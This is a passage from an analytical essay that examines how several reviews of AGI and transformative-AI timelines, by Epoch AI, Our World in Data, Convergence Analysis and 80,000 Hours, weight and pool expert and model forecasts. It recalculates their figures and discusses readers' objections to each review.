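| Samotsvety | 60% | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives combined odds of about 1.34, which is a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%, as published. The same method gives 24% for 2030 and 88% for 2100, and the published figures are 25% and 88%.

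The models do not come out so neatly. Multiplying each 2050 probability by its weight gives

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% = 28.9%

The published figure is 27%. The recalculated figure is higher, and rounding in the table could lower it by at most about 0.7 points, which is not enough to explain the gap. At the other dates, the recalculated figures are lower than Epoch AI's, at 6% instead of 8% for 2030 and 51% instead of 54% for 2100.

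The fitted curves are a likely explanation, because Epoch AI pooled the curves rather than the points in its table. Cotra's model gives 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. A gamma distribution can't rise that steeply between 2030 and 2050 and then flatten that much. A curve that gets reasonably close to all three points must be too high in 2030, too low in 2050 and too high in 2100.

An exponential curve that starts in 2023 with an average wait of 48 years shows the effect:

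| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, as tabulated | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Biological anchors, exponential curve | 14% | 43% | 80% |
| Combined models, using tabulated points | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Combined models, using the exponential curve | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| Combined models, as published | 8% | 27% | 54% |

Changing this one curve moves the combined forecast toward the published numbers at all three dates and matches the one for 2050. Fitting error in the highest-weighted model is therefore large enough to account for most of the difference. This does not reproduce Epoch AI's calculation exactly, since the reviewers also fitted curves to the other four models and may have used a different starting date.

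### How far the weights move the result

The staff's disagreement about the models affects the combined forecast. Using each staff member's own weights instead of the average gives eight probabilities for 2050: 16%, 25%, 26%, 28%, 28%, 35%, 38% and 41%. The lowest comes from the weights of the fifth staff member, who trusted the biological anchors model least, and the highest from those of the third, who trusted that model most.

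| Weights for the models | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 29% | 51% |
| Third staff member | 41% | 69% |
| Fifth staff member | 16% | 33% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 44% |
| Outside-view models only, in their published proportions | 10% | 20% |

The effect on the median is even larger. The combined forecast reaches 50% around 2060 with the third staff member's weights, but only 33% by 2100 with the fifth's. If the outside-view models kept adding probability after 2100 at the same pace as between 2050 and 2100, the fifth staff member's median would fall in the 2180s, more than a century after the third's, even though the two were colleagues rating the same five models.

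The weights hardly matter for the judgment-based forecasts. The eight sets of staff weights give between 54% and 59% for 2050, and equal weights give 53% or 54%. The inputs range only from 40% to 63%, so no choice of weights could move the result outside that range. The staff rated Samotsvety highly, but giving it much less weight would change the result little.

Weights can also be calculated from the forecasts themselves, rather than from anyone's opinion of them. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) fitted curves to three of the sources that Karnofsky had used and weighted each curve by how narrow it was. Biological anchors received 65%, an earlier survey of AI researchers 30% and semi-informative priors 5%. Biological anchors therefore counted for 13 times as much as semi-informative priors, compared with less than twice as much in Epoch AI's review.

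This scheme gives narrow forecasts more weight than wide ones, whether or not their precision is justified. Davidson's model spreads its probability over centuries because it uses so little information about AI, and that much uncertainty may well be appropriate. Epoch AI's weights are subjective, but they at least reflect judgments about whether each method is sound.

### Does the pooling rule matter more than the weights?

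Epoch AI warns that the combined model forecast is sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the pooling method. The weights clearly do affect the forecast, but whether the pooling method matters more depends on which part of the curve one looks at.

Applying the geometric rule to the five models, with the published weights, gives these results:

| Rule applied to the models | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
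|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 6.3% | 28.9% | 51.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 24.2% | 51.0% |

For 2050, changing the rule for combining forecasts moves the combined probability by about 5 points, while switching from one staff member's weights to another's can move it by 25. For 2100, the two rules give almost the same answer, partly because the two models with the most weight happen to give 78% and 20%. These are roughly the same distance from 50% on either side, and the rules differ little when the inputs balance around 50%.

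Both rules give about 51% by 2100, so both put the median shortly before then. The weights affect the median date far more than the rule does.

The upper tail is different because nearly half of the weight (0.47) belongs to the outside-view models. The linear average cannot reach 90% until those models average about 79%, even if the two inside-view models put the probability that TAI has arrived at 100%. It does not reach 90% until 3022. The geometric rule has no such limit. If, on some future date, the two inside-view models are at 99% and the three outside-view models are at 30%, the linear average is 67% and the geometric rule gives 88%. If the inside-view models then reach 99.9%, the linear average stays at 67% while the geometric rule gives 96%.

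On the exponential curve used above, the biological anchors forecast passes 99% in the 2240s. The geometric rule would therefore put the 90% date around the middle of the 23rd century, more than 700 years before the published date. Epoch AI's claim about the pooling method is correct for this end of the distribution, and Epoch AI mentions heavy tails as the reason the judgment-based forecasts are less affected.

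Neither of these late dates deserves much trust. The near-certainty that drives the geometric result comes from the gamma distribution, which always approaches 100% eventually. Cotra's report left a 22% chance that the necessary computation would still be out of reach in 2100, and a curve fitted to the earlier decades is little guide to when, if ever, it would come within reach after that.

The exercise by Grilo and Holm gives some support to Epoch AI's warning, though they compared the linear average with a different alternative. When they fitted lognormal curves to their three sources, the linear average gave a 39% chance of TAI by 2060, while a rule that treats the sources as independent measurements of a single date gave 27%. With loguniform curves, the two rules gave 40% and 41%, so the choice of rule hardly mattered.

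For the judgments, a linear average and the geometric rule both give 24% and 57% for the first two dates. For 2100, the linear average gives 85% and the geometric rule gives 88%. The difference comes mainly from Cotra's personal forecast of 97%, because the geometric rule gives extreme probabilities more influence.

### Is the geometric rule right for the judgments?

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the geometric rule is never right, because it can break the law that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. In its example, three experts forecast three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, the combined probability of each event should be one third, but the geometric rule gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

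The forecasts that Epoch AI pooled show the same inconsistency. Under the geometric rule, the combined chance of arrival is 57.3% by 2050 and 87.7% by 2100, which implies a 30% chance of arrival between those dates. But each forecaster's own chance for that period can be calculated from the table (29% for Samotsvety, for example), and pooling those five numbers with the same rule gives 28%. A linear average gives 28% both ways.

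Commenters on the essay replied that the choice should depend on accuracy. One reported that averaging log odds had clearly outperformed averaging probabilities in the cases he cared about. Another built a simulation in which well-calibrated experts look at the same developing situation at different times, and averaging log odds did better there too. More extreme forecasts in that simulation tend to come from people who looked later and know more, so they deserve the extra influence this method gives them. The essay's author agreed that this was a reasonable example.

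Neither rule can produce a number outside the range of its inputs, a limitation the essay also describes. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two experts who find independent evidence against it each lower their estimate to 25%. Their combined evidence justifies about 10%, but both rules would give 25%. This is probably not a serious fault for AGI forecasts, because the forecasters rely on much of the same evidence.

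I would not, on these arguments, call either rule correct in general.

The choice of rule has little effect on Epoch AI's judgment-based forecast, where the results differ by at most three points at any of the three dates.

### Objections to the inputs and weights

One reader thought the outside-view models deserved much more weight. He argued that Cotra and Karnofsky influence each other and that the forecasters on Metaculus and Samotsvety already take biological anchors into account, so their agreement partly reflects shared influences. Someone who fully accepted this argument and used only the outside-view models would put the chance of TAI by 2050 at about 10%.

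The objection is a good reason not to count the five judgments as five separate pieces of evidence, but a weaker reason to favor the outside-view models. A forecast can be independent of the others and still leave out most of what people know about AI.

Daniel Eth objected to averaging in whole brain emulation, a separate route to TAI, in a comment on *Literature review of TAI timelines*, Sevilla's (2023) announcement of the review. If either of two routes would be enough, having both open should raise the probability. The table's 2050 figures are 47% for biological anchors and 25% for emulation. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%, whereas any average of the two figures is below 47%.

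Sevilla answered that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, implicitly include emulation. This is fair for models that do not specify a route to AGI, but not for biological anchors, which is about training AI systems. The staff rated the emulation model low, so removing it and rescaling the other weights changes the recalculated result by only about one point in 2100 and much less in 2050.

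In Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, Karnofsky gave "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036. The reviewers first fitted his curve as if he had said exactly 10%, and dropped that figure only after a reader objected that this was bound to underestimate his view.

The correction went too far, because a gamma distribution through his other two points reaches 10% in 2024. It gives a probability of around 30% by 2036, which is technically "more than 10%", but few people would describe it that way.

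The effect is small because his weight is only 0.12. If his probability for 2030 were 8% instead of 24%, the recalculated judgment-based forecast for that year would fall from about 24% to 21%, and the forecasts for later dates would stay the same.

Vasco Grilo, who had done the earlier exercise with Holm, pointed out that the two combined medians are 44 years apart and average to 2067. Averaging the two published curves equally instead gives a 42% chance by 2050 and 71% by 2100, which puts the median nearer to 2060. Both calculations count some of the models twice.

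## What do reviews report when they assign no weights?

Many compilers set forecasts side by side and leave readers to judge how much to trust each one, whereas Epoch AI's staff put a number on their trust in each. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, wrote an unweighted review in late 2022, at about the time Epoch AI was preparing its weighted one. The two share much of their material, including the 2022 researcher survey, Cotra's 2020 model, her revised personal forecast, and nearly the same Metaculus forecast, copied a few weeks apart.

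### One line per expert

Roser's chart uses individual answers instead of a survey's published median. His colleague Charlie Giattino used the survey data to calculate the year by which each respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing. The chart shows one vertical line per respondent. For the 2022 survey, it has 356 lines. Half fall before 2061, and 90% fall within a century. A few respondents thought human-level AI would never exist.

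A larger chart adds two older surveys, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues' from 2018 and Zhang's from 2019, which brings the number of experts to 812. It also includes Cotra's forecasts and the Metaculus community prediction, which has a median of 2040. Roser says the chart covers 1,128 people, made up of the 812 experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra.

In a pooled forecast, a median of 2061 could mean that most experts expect human-level AI around 2061, or that their answers are spread widely on either side of that year. The chart shows every answer, so readers can easily see that the experts disagree widely. Epoch AI's combined model forecast, which has a median of 2089, does not show this kind of disagreement.

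The chart's lines do not show how unsure each person is. On average, Zhang's respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2105. The chart reduces that 70-year range to a single line at the 50% date. Roser mentions the wide individual ranges in a note and would like forecasters to also report dates for higher probabilities, such as 80%.

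### What Roser concludes

Roser concludes that experts have no consensus on when transformative AI might arrive, but broadly agree that it is a serious prospect. He writes that most people who study the question see a 50% chance of it arriving within the next 50 years.

He puts little trust in the dates themselves, because experts in a technology are often poor at predicting its future. His example is Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

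The conclusion about 50 years hardly depends on how much one trusts each source. Fifty years from the article's publication is 2073. The three surveys have medians of about 2060, 2061 and 2068, Metaculus has 2040, and Cotra's central estimate is 2050. All of these fall before 2073, so their combined median would too, whatever the weights. Only Cotra's most conservative scenario, with a median of 2090, falls later.

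The conclusion depends on who answered the surveys. The 356 complete answers came from only about 8% of the people contacted for the 2022 survey. Researchers who find the idea of AGI fanciful may have ignored the invitation, which would seriously weaken the claim that experts take it seriously. Roser points to similar surveys whose organisers compared respondents with non-respondents and found only small differences in characteristics such as citations and years in the field. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of these characteristics measures what someone thinks about AGI.

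The result also depends on which forecasts are in the chart. Our World in Data mentions Davidson's semi-informative priors in an appendix, as a very different kind of forecast, but does not plot it. That model gives TAI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, so it would have been a clear exception to the claim about 50 years. Leaving it off the chart has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, whereas Epoch AI gave it 0.28 of the weight among the models.

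Roser also chose which answers to plot from within the surveys. Gruetzemacher asked about AI that could do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks, and Roser plotted the 99% answers because he judged them most comparable with the other surveys. The 90% answers would presumably have given earlier dates. From the 2022 survey, he plotted the answers about HLMI rather than full automation of labour, which respondents tend to place much later.

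### Line counts as weights

Roser assigns no weights, but the chart shows hundreds of survey answers and a single line for Metaculus. For each source, the table lists the number of people behind it, the number of marks it has on the chart, and the weight that Epoch AI's staff chose.

| Source | People | Share of people | Marks on the chart | Epoch AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys | 812 | 72% | 812 | 0.08 (2022 survey only) |
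| Metaculus | 315 | 28% | 1 | 0.23 |
| Cotra | 1 | 0.1% | 4 (three scenarios and an update) | 0.50 as a model, 0.17 as a personal forecast |

Epoch AI's staff trusted Metaculus almost three times as much as the 2022 survey. Roser's chart, however, has 356 lines for that survey and only one for all the Metaculus forecasters together. Cotra also has more marks on the chart than they do.

The choice of what to count changes the apparent date by a decade or more. A reader who judges by the lines will conclude that human-level AI is most likely to arrive around the 2060s. Counting the surveys as one source, Metaculus as another and Cotra's model as a third gives three medians, the middle one being 2050. Replacing Cotra's model with her 2022 update moves the middle to 2040.

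The number of survey lines mostly reflects how many people the organisers invited and how many replied, and neither measures accuracy. Adding the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would raise the number of survey lines from 812 to 2,526, with about two-thirds coming from a single survey. Metaculus would still have one line, however many forecasters joined.

Counting lines also gives old answers the same influence as new ones. More than half of the 812 experts (456) answered in the 2018 and 2019 surveys, before GPT-3. The Metaculus median moved from 2058 to 2040 between March and July 2022, but on a chart like Roser's, that 18-year change moves only one line.

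There are still good reasons to show all the survey answers. A single median doesn't show how much experts disagree, and Metaculus did not survey a defined group as the researchers did. A fairer design might give each source a panel of the same size and show the individual answers inside it. Readers could then see the spread within each source without assuming that the largest source is the most reliable.

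### One entry per source

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, posted its review on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. Its summary table lists forecasts by source, so a survey of 2,778 researchers and a remark by one executive each get one entry. Thirteen of the entries are for individuals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A reader who counts entries will give these people far more influence than the thousands who answered surveys, which is the reverse of the imbalance in Roser's chart.

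The team started with a list of relevant sources and added more as they worked. For individuals, the reviewer listed well-known people in the field, searched for their predictions from the last few years, and checked the results for gaps. Most of these people expected AI soon, so the reviewer looked for sceptics and added Robin Hanson, who thinks human-level AI is at least a century away.

The main finding is that most recent median dates for TAI were 10 to 40 years ahead, or roughly 2034 to 2064. An automatic summary below the post describes this as a 10% to 50% chance of TAI within 10 to 40 years. That understates the finding, because a median date is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The lower percentages in the review come from a separate observation that AI safety specialists usually gave TAI a 10% to 50% chance of arriving within 15 years.

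According to the reviewer, many of the forecasts rely on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that neural networks will become arbitrarily powerful mainly through more computing power. Under this hypothesis, forecasting TAI means estimating how much computation it requires and when developers will be able to afford that much. People who reject the hypothesis often expect later dates, because researchers would first have to discover a different approach.

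The review compares two models that rely on the scaling hypothesis. One is Cotra's. The other is Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" of 2023, which estimates the required computation without any comparison to the brain. It works as follows:

1. Measure how much of an AI's text a judge must read to be 90% sure that a human did not write it.
2. Set the target at the length of a typical scientific paper. An AI that can pass for a scientist over that length could presumably write papers as well as one.
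3. Use a published relationship between training computation and text prediction to estimate how much computation an AI needs to reach the target, and adjust for the fact that human judges are worse than an ideal one.
4. Project when developers will be able to afford this computation, as Cotra did.

The result was a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch AI treated the computation estimate as an upper limit, since there may be more efficient ways to do science than imitating scientists, and had little confidence in the exact result. The same relationship wrongly implies that an ideal judge could identify the language models of the time after reading only a few words.

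The reviewer found it notable that two different methods gave medians only about 20 years apart, given that some experts think AI could take centuries. But the methods are less independent than they look, because both assume the scaling hypothesis, as the reviewer concedes in a footnote, and both use similar projections of spending and hardware costs.

The footnote adds that it is hard to build a quantitative model without a predictable trend in performance. Epoch AI's literature review had already covered three models that do not rely on such a trend: semi-informative priors, the insights-based model and phase transitions. None of them has a median before 2100, so including them would have removed the apparent agreement among the models.

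### How the review handled objections

The review discusses at length reasons to distrust its results. One is that for decades, people have predicted that advanced AI was about 30 years away, and more than a third of the specific medians in the review fall 20 to 40 years after the forecast was made. Another is Hanson's argument that people think about the distant future in simple, abstract terms and neglect the messy details that cause delays.

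The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell identifies four fallacies behind early dates:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
- They assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for machines, so a win at Go looks like a bigger advance than it is, while a game like charades may be much harder for AI.
- They describe machines with words like "understanding", which makes them sound more human than they are.
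- They assume that intelligence needs no body.

These are reasons to doubt a forecast, but they don't provide an alternative date. The table therefore lists the predictions of Mitchell and Yann LeCun, another prominent sceptic, only as "distant". Hanson is the only one of the three with a number. A table of dates will tend to underrepresent people who think nobody can predict the date.

The most serious objection to an unweighted table is that its entries may reflect information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. If a poll respondent has read about the Metaculus forecast, or a forecaster has been listening to AI executives, their predictions are partly copies. The reviewer accepts that some entries may be repetitions but says it is extremely difficult to tell which. Epoch AI separates models from judgments, which addresses part of this problem, while an unweighted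 list leaves all of it to the reader.

In the reviewer's opinion, none of these objections seriously undermines the case for preparing for TAI within the next few decades. That is reasonable as advice, since a moderate chance of early arrival is enough to justify some planning. It would be much weaker as a claim about when TAI will most likely arrive.

### Did the reviewer treat all evidence as equal?

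A reader of the post asked how the reviewer had chosen the individuals, and found it odd to see Hanson next to leading AI researchers. The reader also pointed out that most of the people listed were known to effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that take AI risk seriously and are more likely than sceptics to put numbers on their beliefs.

The reviewer replied that the sources did not deserve equal weight and that future work might make this clearer. The reviewer said Hanson's entry was included to show that such views exist.

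Some of this weighting was already in the post's text and footnotes but not in its table, so a reader who looked only at the table would not know how much the reviewer had relied on each entry. The reviewer gave little weight to the survey answers on full automation of labour. They also largely discounted an informal survey in which Hanson asked roughly 15 experts how far AI had come, and whose answers imply a wait of 372 years. Both decisions are defensible, and both shift the overall picture towards earlier dates.

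Another reader pointed out that the post had omitted a forecast by Samotsvety, whose forecasters, many of them superforecasters, expected AGI earlier than the XPT's experts did. The post had described superforecasters as generally more sceptical of early dates, based on the XPT, whose superforecasters gave a 21% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Epoch AI had recorded Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2050 as 60%. The two groups answered different questions, but their forecasts differ too much to justify a general statement about superforecasters based on only one group. The reviewer had not known about the Samotsvety forecast and promised to include it in later work.

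### Scenarios instead of dates

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) doesn't compile AGI dates, so it doesn't need to weight them. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it is meant to inform policymakers without recommending policies. Its section on future capabilities stops at 2030 and says there is "little expert consensus" on which path AI will take until then.

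The section instead presents four scenarios developed with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and treats all four as plausible:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
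| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and deal with people in limited ways | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, though not in most physical ones | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

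The report does give forecasts for narrower events. In a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024, and superforecasters gave 8%. In another of the institute's studies, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best systems scored under 2% on the full set, and by late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached about 25%.

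Trends are no easier to summarise than opinions. Bengio and colleagues write that AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about 30 minutes, and that this length has doubled every seven months. Four more years at that rate would bring it to about 58 hours, while a doubling time of five months would bring it to about 390 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. Forecasts of computing power vary even within their report. A summary box gives 125-fold growth in the largest training runs by 2030, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold growth if the trend continues. At the stated rate of fivefold growth a year, 125-fold growth would take three years and 3,000-fold growth about five.

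Four scenarios without probabilities are useful to a reader who wants a plan that works in all of them, but less helpful to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for each. The last scenario would meet the common definition of AGI, so the report presents AGI by 2030 as plausible without saying how likely it is. A reader who gives the four scenarios equal weight will get a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, though nobody involved proposed that figure.

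## How did 80,000 Hours compare five groups of forecasters?

Todd (2025) also set no numerical weights in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, but he explained why a reader might trust or distrust each kind of forecaster. 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd co-founded, published the review on 21 March 2025 and later renamed it *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Todd argues that nobody is an expert on when AGI will arrive, so he compares five groups whose expertise covers part of the question. Company leaders and published researchers know about AI, while Metaculus users, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety are experienced forecasters.

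### The strengths and weaknesses of each group

For each group, 80,000 Hours lists a date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving, along with reasons for and against relying on it:

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | See the next systems first; most accurate about recent progress | Selected for optimism; gain from hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
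| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong; would probably give earlier dates by 2025 |
| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Apparently selected for that interest; skill may not carry over to AGI |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the boom of 2023; skill may not carry over |
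| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Extremely good record; know more about AI | Much the same doubts about skill, and more selected to think AI matters |

The leaders' date is the least well supported of the five. In early 2025 they said AGI was two to five years away, without giving probabilities. Todd doesn't explain how he chose their 25% date, but he may have used the early end of that range, since two years from January 2025 is the start of 2027. He expects AGI later than the leaders do, though perhaps by only a few years.

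Todd's main criticism of the researchers is that they have been too pessimistic. In 2022, their median date for AI that could write simple Python code was around 2027. In 2023 they moved it to 2025, although AI could perhaps already write such code that year and definitely could by 2024. The 2025 date is weak evidence of error, since a median leaves an even chance of an earlier arrival. But the 2027 date was three or four years too late, and most of their other dates also moved earlier between the two surveys.

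Some of the researchers' answers also conflict. They gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet they gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task better than people by about 2032, and those tasks include everything an AI researcher does.

The XPT date comes from 33 superforecasters. Todd faults them because their forecasts of growth in training computation have already proved wrong. That mistake matters because so many AGI forecasts depend on that growth. He inferred Samotsvety's 25% date from the team's 28% chance by 2030. He also mentions a later forecast, involving Eli Lifland, one of the team's leaders, of a roughly 25% chance that "superhuman coders", a narrower milestone than AGI, would arrive in 2027.

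The groups most focused on AGI tend to give the earliest dates. They may understand something the others have missed, or people who already expect AGI soon may be the ones who join AI companies and answer questions about it on Metaculus. Todd observes in his companion article that the people who know most about the technology seem to expect AGI soonest. The researchers don't fit that pattern well, since they presumably know more about the technology than the average Metaculus user, yet their 25% date is five years later. Selection would explain this, but so would the researchers' stricter milestone and the earlier date of their survey. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the groups with earlier dates understand more or were already inclined to expect AGI soon.

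### What a 25% date leaves out

The review gives medians for only two of the five groups, the researchers and Metaculus. Other sources give medians for two more. Hadshar reports an XPT median of 2060 for "advanced AI", and Atkinson's refit of Samotsvety's answers for Epoch AI gave 2043.

| Group | 25% date | Median date | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 2026 | None given | – |
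| Metaculus | 2027 | 2031 | 4 |
| Samotsvety | About 2029 | 2043 | About 14 |
| Published researchers | About 2032 | 2047 | About 15 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2047 | 2060 | 13 |

Three of the five 25% dates fall before 2030, but none of the four medians does. The middle 25% date is 2029, while the middle of the medians is around 2045. Todd headed the table as a summary of when AGI will arrive, so a reader who skims it could come away with a date about 16 years earlier than the middle median.

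Todd labels the column clearly, and a 25% date suits his purpose better than a median would. He wants to know whether AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, and people usually prepare for serious dangers well before the odds reach 50%. But a 25% date is a poor basis for checking the forecasts later. If 2026 ends without AGI, the leaders' 25% date could still have been right.

The probability of AGI by 2030 would answer Todd's question more directly. Drawing a straight line between the published points gives about 44% for Metaculus and about 19% for the researchers, whose curve passes 10% in 2027. Samotsvety's figure is 28%. The XPT superforecasters' probability must be well below 25%, since it doesn't reach that level until 2047.

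### "Some weight on all the groups"

Todd gives some weight to each group but does not use a formula to combine them. He concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 realistic, while many expect it to take much longer. Like Epoch AI's staff, he thinks highly of Samotsvety, but he does not say how much more weight he gives it than, for example, the company leaders.

Todd concludes that expert opinion neither rules in nor rules out AGI before 2030. The rough 2030 figures above support this, leaving out the company leaders because they gave no probabilities. Even if the XPT superforecasters had given AGI no chance by 2030, weighting the four remaining groups equally would produce about 23%. To get below 10%, a reader would have to put about two-thirds of the weight on the XPT and split the rest evenly. No weighting could produce more than 44%. The lack of a formula for weighting the groups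 therefore does little to weaken such a broad conclusion.

Metaculus and Samotsvety attract the same kind of forecaster, so giving weight to both counts that kind twice. This overlap would distort a specific probability more. Anyone combining the five groups' forecasts into one number would have to decide how much to correct for it, and Todd offers no guidance.

He prefers to base his own view on the causes of AI progress rather than on the groups' forecasts. In the companion article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, he argues that computing power and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates much past 2030. Either AI becomes able to speed up its own development by about then, or progress slows. He considers the two outcomes roughly equally likely, though his estimate for the first varies between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". Even odds are higher than any of the 2030 figures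 above, but he is mostly forecasting AI that can contribute substantially to AI research. He thinks AI that can do almost all remote work may take longer.

The companion article also cites Epoch AI's 2023 review as support because all of the review's forecasts are consistent with AGI before 2030. That is true, but any probability above zero would meet this standard. Todd acknowledges that some of the probabilities are low, and he sets a stricter standard by calling anything below 10% clearly overconfident. All five of Epoch AI's model-based forecasts are below 10%.

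### The plane that might explode

Todd argues that non-experts shouldn't treat the disagreement as a reason to do nothing. If 30% of experts say that your plane is going to explode and 70% say it won't, he says, you should act as though there is a significant risk.

The 30% is an illustration rather than a survey result, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A passenger should refuse to board whenever the probability of an explosion, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from missing the flight. Missing a flight is so minor compared with dying that even a 1% chance would be enough. The analogy works well against people who treat disagreement as a reason to ignore the subject.

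It helps less in deciding how much to do. Preparing for AGI can mean anything from writing a contingency plan to changing careers or restricting an industry, and the last two require far greater sacrifices than missing a flight. A 20% chance of AGI by 2030 might easily justify the plan but not the restrictions. The exact probability matters for those decisions, and Todd has said he is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers.

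The comparison to an exploding plane also assumes that the event is a disaster, whereas AGI could turn out well or badly. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* makes a related complaint about an earlier version of the analogy, in which half of a plane's engineers see a 10% risk of a crash. Its author points out that one could also summarise the survey behind that analogy as showing that twice as many AI researchers expected a good outcome as a bad one. The author wouldn't rely heavily on either summary, because the survey had a low response rate and an unrepresentative sample.

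Todd's version is about when AGI arrives, so he needs a separate argument that its arrival would be dangerous. He partly answers the problem of unrepresentative experts by asking readers only not to be confident that AGI won't come soon, since biased samples make confidence in either direction harder to justify. In the companion article, he uses the same analogy to argue more modestly that non-experts shouldn't assume the plane is definitely safe. This conclusion is easier to defend because it concerns what to believe and leaves open what to do.

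### Objections from readers

When Todd posted the companion article, which used the same groups, on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers thought it was a mistake to open with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One wrote that company heads have every incentive to predict AGI as soon as possible, and that nobody takes tobacco executives' word on the safety of tobacco. Another pointed to Elon Musk, who had announced almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

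Todd replied that the question was about capabilities rather than harm. Someone who wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry, without deferring to it. He added that his argument didn't depend on the executives. The first critic was unconvinced and wondered whether anyone had checked how accurate industry leaders' past predictions were. Such a record would be better evidence than either analogy. Todd comes closest to providing one in the review when he claims that AI leaders have been among the most accurate recently, but he gives no figures.

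A reader also objected that AGI before 2029 was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own revenue projection for that year, reportedly $100 billion to $120 billion. Todd agreed, but suggested that OpenAI might think investors wouldn't believe a higher figure. Another reader asked whether OpenAI was truthful only when it predicted AGI soon. Todd answered that he didn't especially trust OpenAI's statements either way, and that companies were most worth listening to about specific capabilities in the next two or three years. This limit is sensible, but it leaves little reason to give company leaders their own row in a table of AGI dates.

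Other readers thought Todd had set aside the cautious forecasts too quickly. One cited a superforecaster median of 2081 and a researcher median of 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. The 2081 date appears to come from the XPT's question about Nick Bostrom. Todd used the XPT's question about "advanced AI", which has a median about 20 years earlier.

Todd defended discounting the superforecasters by citing the weaknesses listed in his table. One of them, that skill at near-term questions may not carry over to AGI, applies equally to Metaculus and Samotsvety. A stronger reason is that the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT, although Samotsvety's forecast came only about three months after theirs. A critic accused Todd of emphasizing expert opinion only where it supported his thesis. This is unfair to the review, which lists weaknesses for every group, but it has some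 force against an article that opens with three chief executives.

Todd responded to the 2116 date by saying that respondents to the same survey gave AI a 25% chance of doing every task better than people by 2032. He suspected that they hadn't thought carefully about "all jobs", or that they expected people to keep preferring humans as priests or artists. His review reports a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079 but omits the median. A comment under *When do experts think human level AI will be created* similarly criticizes another article for reporting 2047 without 2116.

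The omission matters for Todd's table because the researchers' 25% date would have fallen after 2079 if he had used occupations instead of tasks. That would have made them the latest of the five groups by more than 30 years. Carelessness is not much of a reason to keep the task date and drop the occupation date, because if the respondents were careless about occupations, they may have been careless about tasks too. The charge of inconsistency also needs care, because the organisers put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile them.

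One reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against early AGI dates. Todd declined, saying his investments were already heavily exposed to AGI arriving early.

### What the 2026 update changed

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours was still using Metaculus figures from December 2024. The current version has newer ones in its text:

| Metaculus forecast | 25% date | Median date | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
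| December 2024 | 2027 | 2031 | Over 1,000 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Nearly 2,000 |

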